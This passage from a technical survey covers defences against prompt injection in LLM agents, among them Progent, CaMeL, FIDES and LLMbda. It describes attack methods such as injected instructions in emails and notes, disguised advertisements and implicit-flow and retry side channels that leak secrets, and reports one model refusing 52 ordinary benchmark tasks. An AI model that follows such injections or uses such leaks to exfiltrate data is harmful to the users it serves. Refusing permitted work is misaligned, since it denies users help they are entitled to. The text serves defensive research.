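On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, and utility stayed about the same. The approver accepted every request automatically, to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement gives no protection when every request is approved, so the 1.0% mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies while reading a fixed set of injections. The initial policy alone, with no updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only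 6% of updates needed approval, so such reviews may be practical.

Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks meant to make the agent recommend a different hotel. Progent can't prevent these because choosing a hotel is part of the user's task. Progent also doesn't address attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

### Who writes the policy

The main weakness of this approach is that the theorem holds whether the policy is good or bad. Sterling acknowledges that his own design will enforce a badly specified rule even when the result is wrong for the real business.

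A policy can be too loose, as Alice's would be if it restricted email but not a calendar tool that sends invitations to any address. Shi and colleagues saw a related failure on ASB, another benchmark, where Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the policy-writing model allowed them. A policy can also be too strict. Narisetty and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, whose developers found that Progent and similar defences blocked legitimate work.

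Writing policies by hand takes effort, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that people make mistakes when they do it. Letting a language model write them is easier, and AWS offers this for both Cedar and Dogwood (AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). But Narisetty and colleagues point out that using a model this way makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that people can verify the mechanism. People can still verify the rules the model produces, and several remedies depend on this.

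Software can check a policy before anyone uses it. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that checks whether generated rules fit the available tools, then flags policies that seem too permissive or too restrictive. Progent has a type checker and a tool that finds overlapping conditions. These checks can catch a rule that permits everything or one that can never apply, but they can't determine whether Alice wanted her accountant on the list of recipients.

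Developers can also try a policy before enforcing it. AWS has a mode that only records what the policy would have decided. This is a good way to find rules that would block legitimate work, but it is probably less useful for finding rules that are too loose, because ordinary use may include few attacks or none.

Another remedy is to limit what can influence the policy. Progent's model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees any untrusted data. It later decides, without seeing the result of the latest tool call, whether the policy may need an update, but it does see that result when it writes the update. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and derives all permissions from the user's authenticated request, so text from a model or a web page cannot add any. As a result, an agent may be unable to follow a to-do list that arrives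 by email, because the user's request doesn't mention the tools the list requires. *PACE* proves its guarantees for a strict configuration, but its experiments use a more permissive one that can restore some blocked calls, so its low attack success rates were not measured on the system that the theorems cover.

Organisations can combine model-generated policies with fixed rules. In Progent, a company could forbid payments to new accounts in every task, and no policy that a model writes for a single task could override this. In Sterling, a human expert writes a structured description of a field such as healthcare billing, and a language model derives the rules from it. The expert does the part that models do worst, but somebody still has to check that the derived rules match what the expert meant.

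### An independent test on a weaker model

Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks that aimed to make the policy-writing model grant extra permissions, with every request approved automatically. Attack success rose only slightly. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with freely available weights, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites with all the injection tasks in the same suite, and ran each pairing three times.

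Their adaptive attack was meant to make the policy-writing model permit the harmful action by describing it as a routine step the user had already authorised.

| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

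Progent reduced mean attack success about sixfold, and the adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand adaptive attackers, because an attack that does worse than the standard text is probably a poor one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the mild wording made the agent less likely to obey, which outweighed any effect on the policy. The workspace suite doesn't test the defence, because the model ignored the injections even without Progent. The mean therefore depends on 16 user tasks in two suites, with one small model and one hand-written attack template.

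Under the standard attack, the protection also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw little loss of utility with GPT-4o, so a stronger model writing the policies might avoid much of the drop in completed tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks optimised with the model's gradients, or attacks that use only calls the policy already allows. An optimised attack could still fail if the approver refuses every expansion. The monitor offers no protection against an attack that stays within the policy, because allowing those calls is consistent with its theorem.

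## Planning before any untrusted data is read

A monitor limits what an agent can do once an attacker has influenced the model. Another approach keeps the attacker's text away from the model that chooses the actions. If that model plans the whole task from Alice's request alone, before the agent opens the attacker's email, nothing in the email can add a step to the plan.

### Two models with different privileges

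In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes Alice's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted data. The quarantined model reads untrusted data and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as $VAR1.

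If Alice asks for a summary of her latest email, the task runs as follows:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text of the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to Alice.

The privileged model receives the names $VAR1 and $VAR2 but never their contents. The attacker's instruction to fetch a page reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot fetch anything. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can verify that the answer is harmless, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

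Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also assumes that Alice's request is trustworthy, which is false if she pastes in text from an attacker's website. The attacker can still influence what Alice reads, for example by planting text in a summary to persuade her to copy some scrambled private data into a form on the attacker's site.

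### A correct plan with the wrong address

Suppose Alice says, "Send Bob the document he asked for. The name of the document and his address are in my meeting notes." The privileged model plans to open the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. But an attacker who was at the meeting and can edit the notes adds an instruction to give a different address. The quarantined model follows this instruction, and Alice's document goes to the attacker.

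The agent carried out exactly the steps Alice wanted, but the attack changed a value that one of them used. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they stop a value from becoming a command but cannot ensure that the value is correct.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, identified this flaw and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison accepted the criticism and called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that did not rely on more AI.

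### How CaMeL handles the request

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its plan as a program. For Alice's request, a simplified version might be:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
doc_name = quarantined_llm("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, type=Text)
address  = quarantined_llm("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=EmailAddress)
document = read_file(doc_name)
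send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The program is written in a restricted form of Python, which language models already write well. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the restrictions exclude features that make a program's possible paths hard to determine, such as arbitrary "while" loops.

A special interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When it reaches a line that uses the quarantined model, the model's answer must have the type the program specifies. A paragraph of instructions therefore can't become the value of `address`, but the attacker's email address can, because it has the right type.

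The interpreter therefore attaches a label, which CaMeL calls a capability, to every value. The label records the value's sources and who may read it. In this example, the label on `address` shows that it came from the notes through the quarantined model. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or blocks the call.

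Suppose only Alice and Bob may read the document, and the policy permits an email only if every recipient may read the attachment. The interpreter sends the document if `address` is Bob's. If `address` is the attacker's, the interpreter refuses the call or asks Alice to approve it.

This policy does not prevent every attack on the request. An attacker could change the document's name in the notes to that of another document that Bob is allowed to read, and the interpreter would send Bob the wrong one. If Alice has never shared the document with Bob, the interpreter will also block the email, even though she explicitly asked for it.

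### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee exactly. A control-flow plan is a program that uses the values returned by earlier steps to determine which tools run and in what order. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan that depends only on trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions. It is "CaMeL-secure" under a given policy if it has control-flow integrity and every tool call satisfies the policy.

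The privileged model reads only trusted text, so untrusted data cannot affect the program it writes. The interpreter makes only the calls in that program, and untrusted data enters only after the program is complete, as the values of variables. Control-flow integrity therefore holds whatever the quarantined model outputs.

Planning before reading untrusted data does not stop branch steering, in which an attacker influences which of the program's existing paths the agent takes. If the program says to accept a meeting when Alice's calendar is free and decline it otherwise, an attacker who can write to the calendar can choose whether the agent accepts. The attacker still can't make the agent delete the calendar, because no path in the program does so.

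The argument also depends on the interpreter working correctly. Researchers have since found ways for information to leak through CaMeL. The next section covers these leaks and the rules for labels.

CaMeL's developers claim "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration", in a passage Willison quotes, but they also write that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved". Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving actions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

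### Checking the plan before it runs

Having the whole plan in advance also lets software check it for mistakes before the agent does anything. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to do this. It translates CaMeL's program into a finite set of states, and a model checker then examines every path through them.

One example is an agent for a company's security team, with a rule that nobody may cut a computer off from the network without approval. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only when it reaches the disconnection step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start. It also shows the privileged model a path that breaks the rule, so the model can add the missing step.

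CaMeLoT can check requirements that something must eventually happen, such as that the agent closes or escalates every incident ticket it opens. By Schneider's theorem, a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it cannot enforce such requirements, but the model checker can examine all the runs that the plan allows. The check covers only the plan, so a ticket could still be left open if a tool fails. CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans because it assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times. The interpreter must still enforce rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document.

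### Results and cost on AgentDojo

Narisetty and colleagues report the main results from CaMeL's developers, who tested it with OpenAI's o3 model under attack. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

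The loss of utility can be much larger with other models. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models, using adaptive attacks in which a language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, learning only how often each version had succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an injection cannot defeat a defence that tracks where values come from, if its policies are correct. The test supports this, although six rounds is a small number for an attacker.

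One drawback is that the planner must write code for data it has not seen. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at the output, but CaMeL's planner must know the format in advance. Both the original developers and Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add it to the tool descriptions.

### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's argument depends on the privileged model reading only trusted text, a condition that can fail when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without any policies, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent read the applicants' details from a database that contained an injection. A coordinating agent then put the summary in a message to the third agent, which handled notifications.

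The third agent treated this message as its user's request, so its privileged model took the injection as a trusted instruction and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the data to an outside address. The system as a whole lacked control-flow integrity even though each agent had it.

In multi-CaMeL, each message between agents has separate parts for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Every agent's plan then depends only on trusted text, so the combined plan does too. This result is a narrow example of the composition theorems that the April 2026 survey called for. It applies only to systems in which each agent takes requests from exactly one source, either another agent or the user. It does not cover agents that share a memory or communicate as peers.

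They tested both versions on AgentDojo's tasks, dividing each suite's tools among two to four agents under a coordinator. The table gives the share of the 97 user tasks that each system completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
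| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the tasks, perhaps because they resembled a test of prompt injection, which partly explains its low results. On the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. CaMeL reduced task completion less for the newer models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the drop will continue to shrink as models get better at planning.

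The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The experiment used AgentDojo's fixed attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so for that model the experiment can only measure the protection's drawbacks, not how much it helps.

Most of the failures happened because the agent committed to a plan before it saw the data, then found that it needed a step the plan did not contain. Sometimes the agent did not notice a problem at all. In another benchmark, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the coordinator's program continued with the wrong data.

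### What other designs give up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents that deliberately cannot do some tasks. Their six patterns include the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL's method of writing a program. The other four make different sacrifices:

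| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any task in which it must use what a tool returns | Nothing through the results, since the model never reads them |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any results | Steps that depend on the results | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
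| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Details that do not fit the permitted answers | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Replies that need the original wording | Influence the query |

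For example, an agent might look through Alice's files for this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Under map-reduce, the only harm a malicious file can do is to be wrongly counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by writing a fake invoice. Context minimisation is aimed at malicious users instead. A customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, but the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply.

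The restrictions can remove much of what makes an agent useful. In one of the paper's case studies, a coding agent needs information from documentation that an attacker may have written. In the safest design, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, so the coding agent gets no explanations or examples. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wonders whether even this is safe, because a cleverly chosen function name might prompt the agent to do something destructive.

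### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Ma and colleagues sort user requests by how much they leave to outside content:

- A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street".
- A parameter-open request gives the action but leaves some details to outside content, such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file.
- An action-open request leaves the action itself to outside content, such as "Do all the tasks on my to-do list".

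Fixed plans suit fully specified requests, and CaMeL's labels and policies exist mainly for parameter-open ones. Action-open requests are much harder to handle. If a to-do list includes booking a hotel, the agent can book one only if the planner allowed for that action without having seen the list. These requests are also the most dangerous for an undefended agent. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds.

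AgentDojo contains few such tasks. Ma and colleagues classify only 4 of the 57 user tasks in three of its suites as action-open. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring an agent to change its plan as it works. A defence that never changes its plan can therefore do well on AgentDojo but be of little use for more open-ended work.

AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require replanning. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a web page that tells the agent to log in before paying. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. With GPT-4o, the results were:

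| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Choosing tools in advance | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL also scored zero on both measures with the three other models in the main comparison. Its perfect security result means little here, because an agent that completes no tasks may not get far enough for an injection to matter. Li and colleagues blame the fixed plan for the loss of utility, and it is probably the main reason. But Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies written for each suite, so the set-up may also have contributed. Three of AgentDyn's developers also helped to create DRIFT, which did best of the four defences in the table.

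DRIFT makes an initial plan but uses a language model to check whether a departure from it is consistent with the user's request. This recovers some utility but loses the guarantee, because an attacker can try to manipulate that check. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks raised the success rate against DRIFT from 3.6% to 7.7%.

Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to resist injections may be more practical. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, completed 55.0% of their tasks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. But those attacks were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues beat Meta SecAlign, among other defences, with adaptive attacks.

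### Plans for an agent that cannot see the screen

Fixed plans seem especially unsuited to computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. Such an agent normally looks at the screen after every action to decide what to do next. A privileged planner can't look at the screen, because a web page shown there may contain an injection.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), whose team included two of CaMeL's developers, got around this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* by having the planner anticipate what might appear on the screen. At each stage of the plan, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined model checks a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter chooses the matching branch. The plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo.

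They tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as web browsers and spreadsheets, and report that it retains up to 57% of the performance of an undefended frontier model. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. The protected agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) when it had a single attempt. A user who ran five attempts would need some way to tell which one had worked.

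The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A variant that called the planner again before every action, still without showing it the screen, used 29.6 times as many and solved a similar number of tasks.

The planner's quality mattered more than which model operated the computer. Three very different models solved between 65.0% and 68.3% of 60 tasks, given five attempts at each. A better planner could therefore recover more of the lost utility without weakening control-flow integrity.

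But control-flow integrity protects less when the actions are mouse clicks. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The plan already included a step to dismiss cookie banners, so the vision model returned the advertisement's location, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped a simple version of the attack but not one that used a different advertisement format. They also got past a check by a second vision model by altering an advertisement's pixels. A policy at the tool call helps little, because the call doesn't indicate whether a click at given coordinates will log Alice in, delete a file or open the attacker's page.

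## Tracking where data comes from and where it may go

CaMeL caught the false address in Alice's meeting notes because its interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it. This method, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s and works with or without a fixed plan.

### Labels and how they combine

The simplest useful labels record whether an attacker could have written a piece of data and whether it must stay secret, which gives four combinations.

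| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Trusted, public | Alice's request for a summary |
| Untrusted, public | The attacker's email, which the attacker has already seen |
| Trusted, secret | Alice's account number |
| Untrusted, secret | Text that draws on both the email and the account number |

It is always safe to treat public data as secret, or trusted data as untrusted, but the reverse can cause a leak or let an attacker in. This gives the labels an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". Trusted public data may flow anywhere. Untrusted public data and trusted secret data may each flow to "untrusted, secret", but neither may flow to the other. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label that both may flow to. For example, the join of the email's label and the account number's label is "untrusted, secret". A set of labels with this kind of order and joins is called a lattice.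 (Strictly, a lattice also has a second operation, which these systems don't need.)

A label can also list the people who may read the data. If one document's label lists Alice, Bob and Carol, and another's lists Bob, Carol and Dan, only Bob and Carol may read text derived from both.

A result carries the join of the labels of all its inputs. For a language model, the inputs include everything in the context, because any part of it might affect the answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this rule is conservative and mentions a more permissive method that finds the messages that matter and regenerates the answer from those alone.

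Each sink has a limit, and the monitor allows a call only if the data's label may flow to that limit. Anyone who runs a web server can read the requests it receives, so the limit for a web request is "untrusted, public". In the attack on Alice, the labels change as follows:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for a summary | trusted, public | trusted, public |
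| The assistant looks up the account number | trusted, secret | trusted, secret |
| The assistant reads the attacker's email | untrusted, public | untrusted, secret |
| The model proposes to fetch the attacker's page | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |
| The model writes the summary | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |

The monitor denies the fetch because secret data may not flow to a public sink. It allows the summary, since Alice may read her own secrets.

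The two-state policy would also have denied this fetch, but it stopped the assistant from comparing two web pages. With labels, reading the first page makes the context untrusted but leaves it public, so the assistant can fetch the second. If the model follows an instruction on the first page to look up Alice's account number, the context becomes secret, and the monitor denies any later fetch.

Costa and colleagues combine two basic policies. One allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and the data it uses are trusted. The other allows data to be sent through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is permitted to read the data. The second policy limits what an attacker can learn through an injection, but it does not stop the injection from choosing an action.

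### Noninterference as a formula

Labels are useful only if they are right, and noninterference defines what "right" means. Choose a label m and imagine an observer who sees all data whose label may flow to m, and nothing else. Write s₁ ∼ₘ s₂ if this observer cannot distinguish two states of the system. A program P satisfies noninterference for m if

s₁ ∼ₘ s₂ ⟹ P(s₁) ∼ₘ P(s₂).

For secrecy, m is "untrusted, public". The two starting states might differ only in Alice's account number, and the formula requires all public results to be the same. For integrity, m is "trusted, secret". The two states differ only in untrusted data, such as the wording of the attacker's email, and all trusted results must be the same.

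Schneider showed that a monitor watching a single run cannot enforce noninterference exactly, because the property compares runs. Labels address this by carrying information about the other runs. If the labelling is sound, a public label on a value means that the value would have been the same with a different account number. This is hard to prove for everything a program can do, including skipping an action.

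### How FIDES keeps the context clean

Under a strict policy, an assistant that has read an untrusted email can't take consequential actions for the rest of the session. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to avoid this. Its planner is a language model that chooses one step at a time, so it can respond to what it finds, whereas CaMeL's planner writes the whole program first.

Suppose Alice says, "Check my latest three emails, and if one asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar." FIDES handles this as follows:

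1. The planner asks to read the emails. FIDES stores each untrusted part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Any trusted parts stay visible.
2. The planner has a quarantined model check whether the emails ask for a meeting, and restricts the answer to yes or no. The software enforces this by preventing the model from generating anything else.
3. The planner looks at the answer.
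4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the details, which go into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without seeing its contents.

The choice of tool and each argument have separate labels. A policy can therefore require trusted data to determine a message's recipient but allow untrusted text in its body.

The yes-or-no answer in step 3 is untrusted, so under the strict rule it would taint the planner's context. FIDES includes the answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can exempt answers that can carry only one bit. An attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit, but can still choose the answer. A planner that asks ten such questions gives the attacker ten bits of influence.

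### What FIDES proves and measures

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy for the loop that connects the planner to the tools, whatever the tools are. They treat the model as a deterministic function. For a fixed sequence of agent steps, the function g describes the effect of those steps on the stored data. Explicit secrecy means that if two stores d₁ and d₂ have the same public data, then so do g(d₁) and g(d₂).

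This is weaker than noninterference because it doesn't cover what the choice of steps reveals. For example, the agent could still reveal whether Alice's account number is odd or even by which public document it chooses to publish. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because, they argue, noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. They note that web browsers make a similar compromise.

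They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policies fell for 152 injections, by their own count after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With policies, no attacks succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. They had labelled as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, so this result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but not that a developer would get them right. The experiment is more informative about utility:

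| Share of tasks completed, no attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies. With o1, a stronger model, the advantage was 16 points. But FIDES with GPT-4o still completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent without policies. Some failures were intended, such as refusing to make a payment after reading instructions for it in an untrusted file. In other cases, GPT-4o confused the variables or failed to use the quarantined model.

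This test did not include the exception for restricted answers. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, so the planner changed the password based only on a large transaction amount. The policy allowed this because the amounts were trusted data.

### FIDES in a commercial framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker files a report containing an instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but this marks its context as private, and the software then blocks the comment because the commenting tool accepts only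 public data. A developer can have the software ask a person for approval instead.

Developers must label their data sources. The announcement says that a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, while Microsoft's documentation gives "untrusted, public" as the default. The second default protects better against injections, but it wouldn't stop a secret from leaking if a developer forgot to label it. By default, the software hides untrusted results in variables. If a developer turns this off, one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it.

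Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* also describes prototypes based on the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

### The branch that is not taken

Labels can miss a leak when a program reveals a secret by not doing something. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found this flaw in CaMeL. A slightly simplified version of their example is:

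```
rich = True
if balance <= 1000000:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("m@evil.com", "rich!")
```

CaMeL would block an email sent directly from a branch that depends on a secret balance. It also labels a variable as secret if the program changes it inside such a branch. Suppose a program starts with a public variable `rich` set to true, changes it to false if the balance is a million or less, and then sends an email only if `rich` is true. With a balance of 500, `rich` becomes false and secret, and no email goes out. With a balance of two million, the program skips the change, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. The interpreter therefore allows the email, and the attacker learns that the balance is above a million.

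Researchers have known about this problem, called an implicit flow, since the 1970s. Information passes through the program's decisions without being copied. In CaMeL, the attacker does not write the program, so the leak can happen only if the privileged model writes code like this, perhaps because the user pasted in hostile text. The example shows that CaMeL's labels do not guarantee noninterference, but it does not show how often CaMeL's plans leak in practice.

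The retry loop causes a second leak. When a program fails, ordinary Python code outside CaMeL's label tracking requests another program from the privileged model. A secret can affect whether the policy blocks an attempt, but the next attempt starts without a label recording that dependence. Each failure reveals at most one bit, but the loop can test something different each time, and fourteen yes-or-no results are enough to identify a four-digit number. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce this leak, but without a formal guarantee.

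Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value trusted. CaMeL's developers had already demonstrated side channels in their system, which are ways to infer a secret from the agent's behavior. Narisetty and colleagues identify these as the same problem of implicit flows.

### A programming language for agents

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and its labelling rules come with a proof. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language that theorists use to reason about programs. An LLMbda program can send a message to a language model and receive a reply, which may itself be code to run. It can also fork the conversation, working in a temporary copy that it then discards, or clear the conversation.

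These operations are enough to build a quarantined model. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, asks a question about the attacker's email in the copy, and keeps only the answer, so the email never enters the main conversation. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture. In LLMbda it is a few lines of code, and the theorem still holds if a developer changes them.

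Every value has a label. The conversation also has one, which is the join of the labels of everything sent to it. The interpreter also keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current step. If the model writes code after reading untrusted text, that code runs with an untrusted label, and everything it computes is untrusted.

LLMbda prevents the leak in the example above because a value chosen by an `if` carries the label of the condition, whichever branch runs. The conversation needs a separate rule because programs can change it. Suppose a program tells the model to remember "x = false", then tells it "set x = true" only if a secret is true, and then asks for x. If the secret is true, the interpreter stops the program when it tries to send the second message, because a decision that depends on a secret is not allowed to change a public conversation. If the secret is false, the program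 finishes normally, so an observer who can tell whether it finished still learns one bit.

### The noninterference theorem

The main theorem allows for this remaining leak and for the randomness of language models. Garby and colleagues call the property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Let C₀ and C₁ be two conversations and e₀ and e₁ two programs with their data. The theorem states that, for every label m,

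C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁ ⟹ ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ.

Here pc is the label for the decisions so far, and ⟦…⟧ₘ gives the probability of each final outcome as the observer sees it. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, because some runs never finish or stop with an error. The symbol ⌣ says the two sets of probabilities are compatible, which means some third set is at least as large as both for every outcome and still sums to at most 1.

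For example, suppose a program produces A or B with these probabilities, depending on Alice's account number:

| Outcome | Number is 1234 | Number is 5678 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does not finish | 0.2 | 0.1 | |

The larger values sum to 1, so the two columns are compatible. If the unfinished runs had all finished in the right way, both account numbers would have given A and B equal probability. If every run finished and B had a probability of 0.6 in the second column, the larger values would sum to 1.1. The theorem rules this out for any LLMbda program in which the account number is secret and the outcome is public.

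"Probabilistic" means that the theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes, not single runs, which can differ by chance. Comparing single runs would miss a program that only makes one answer more likely for some account numbers. "Termination-insensitive" means that the theorem allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. This leak is limited because the statistical distance between the two columns is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the example, both are 0.15. If every run finishes, the observer's probabilities must be identical. The theorem does not cover how long a run takes. It also covers only one run at a time, so a user who restarts the assistant whenever it stops could recreate CaMeL's retry leak, which the proof would not rule out.

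The proof uses a second version of the language's rules, which skips any computation that depends on data the observer cannot see and uses a dummy value instead. Garby and colleagues show that this version gives the same probabilities for both starting points, and that these probabilities are never smaller than the real ones and sum to at most 1. They can therefore serve as the third set in the definition.

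### When untrusted data has to count as trusted

Strict noninterference for integrity would prevent an assistant from paying a bill whose amount is in an email, because the amount is untrusted. LLMbda therefore has an explicit endorsement operation that relabels a value as trusted. For example, a program might ask a quarantined model to sort an email into one of eight categories, then endorse the category so that it can appear in the subject line of a reply. If the program checks that the answer is one of the eight, an attacker can influence the subject line by at most three bits.

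Endorsement gives up the integrity guarantee for the value it relabels. A second theorem shows that it doesn't weaken secrecy, so a secret stays secret after it is endorsed. If the observer sees all public data, trusted or not, the first theorem still holds whatever the attacker writes and whatever the program endorses. An attacker's code also can't endorse its own results, because an endorsement has no effect when untrusted data determined whether the program would reach it.

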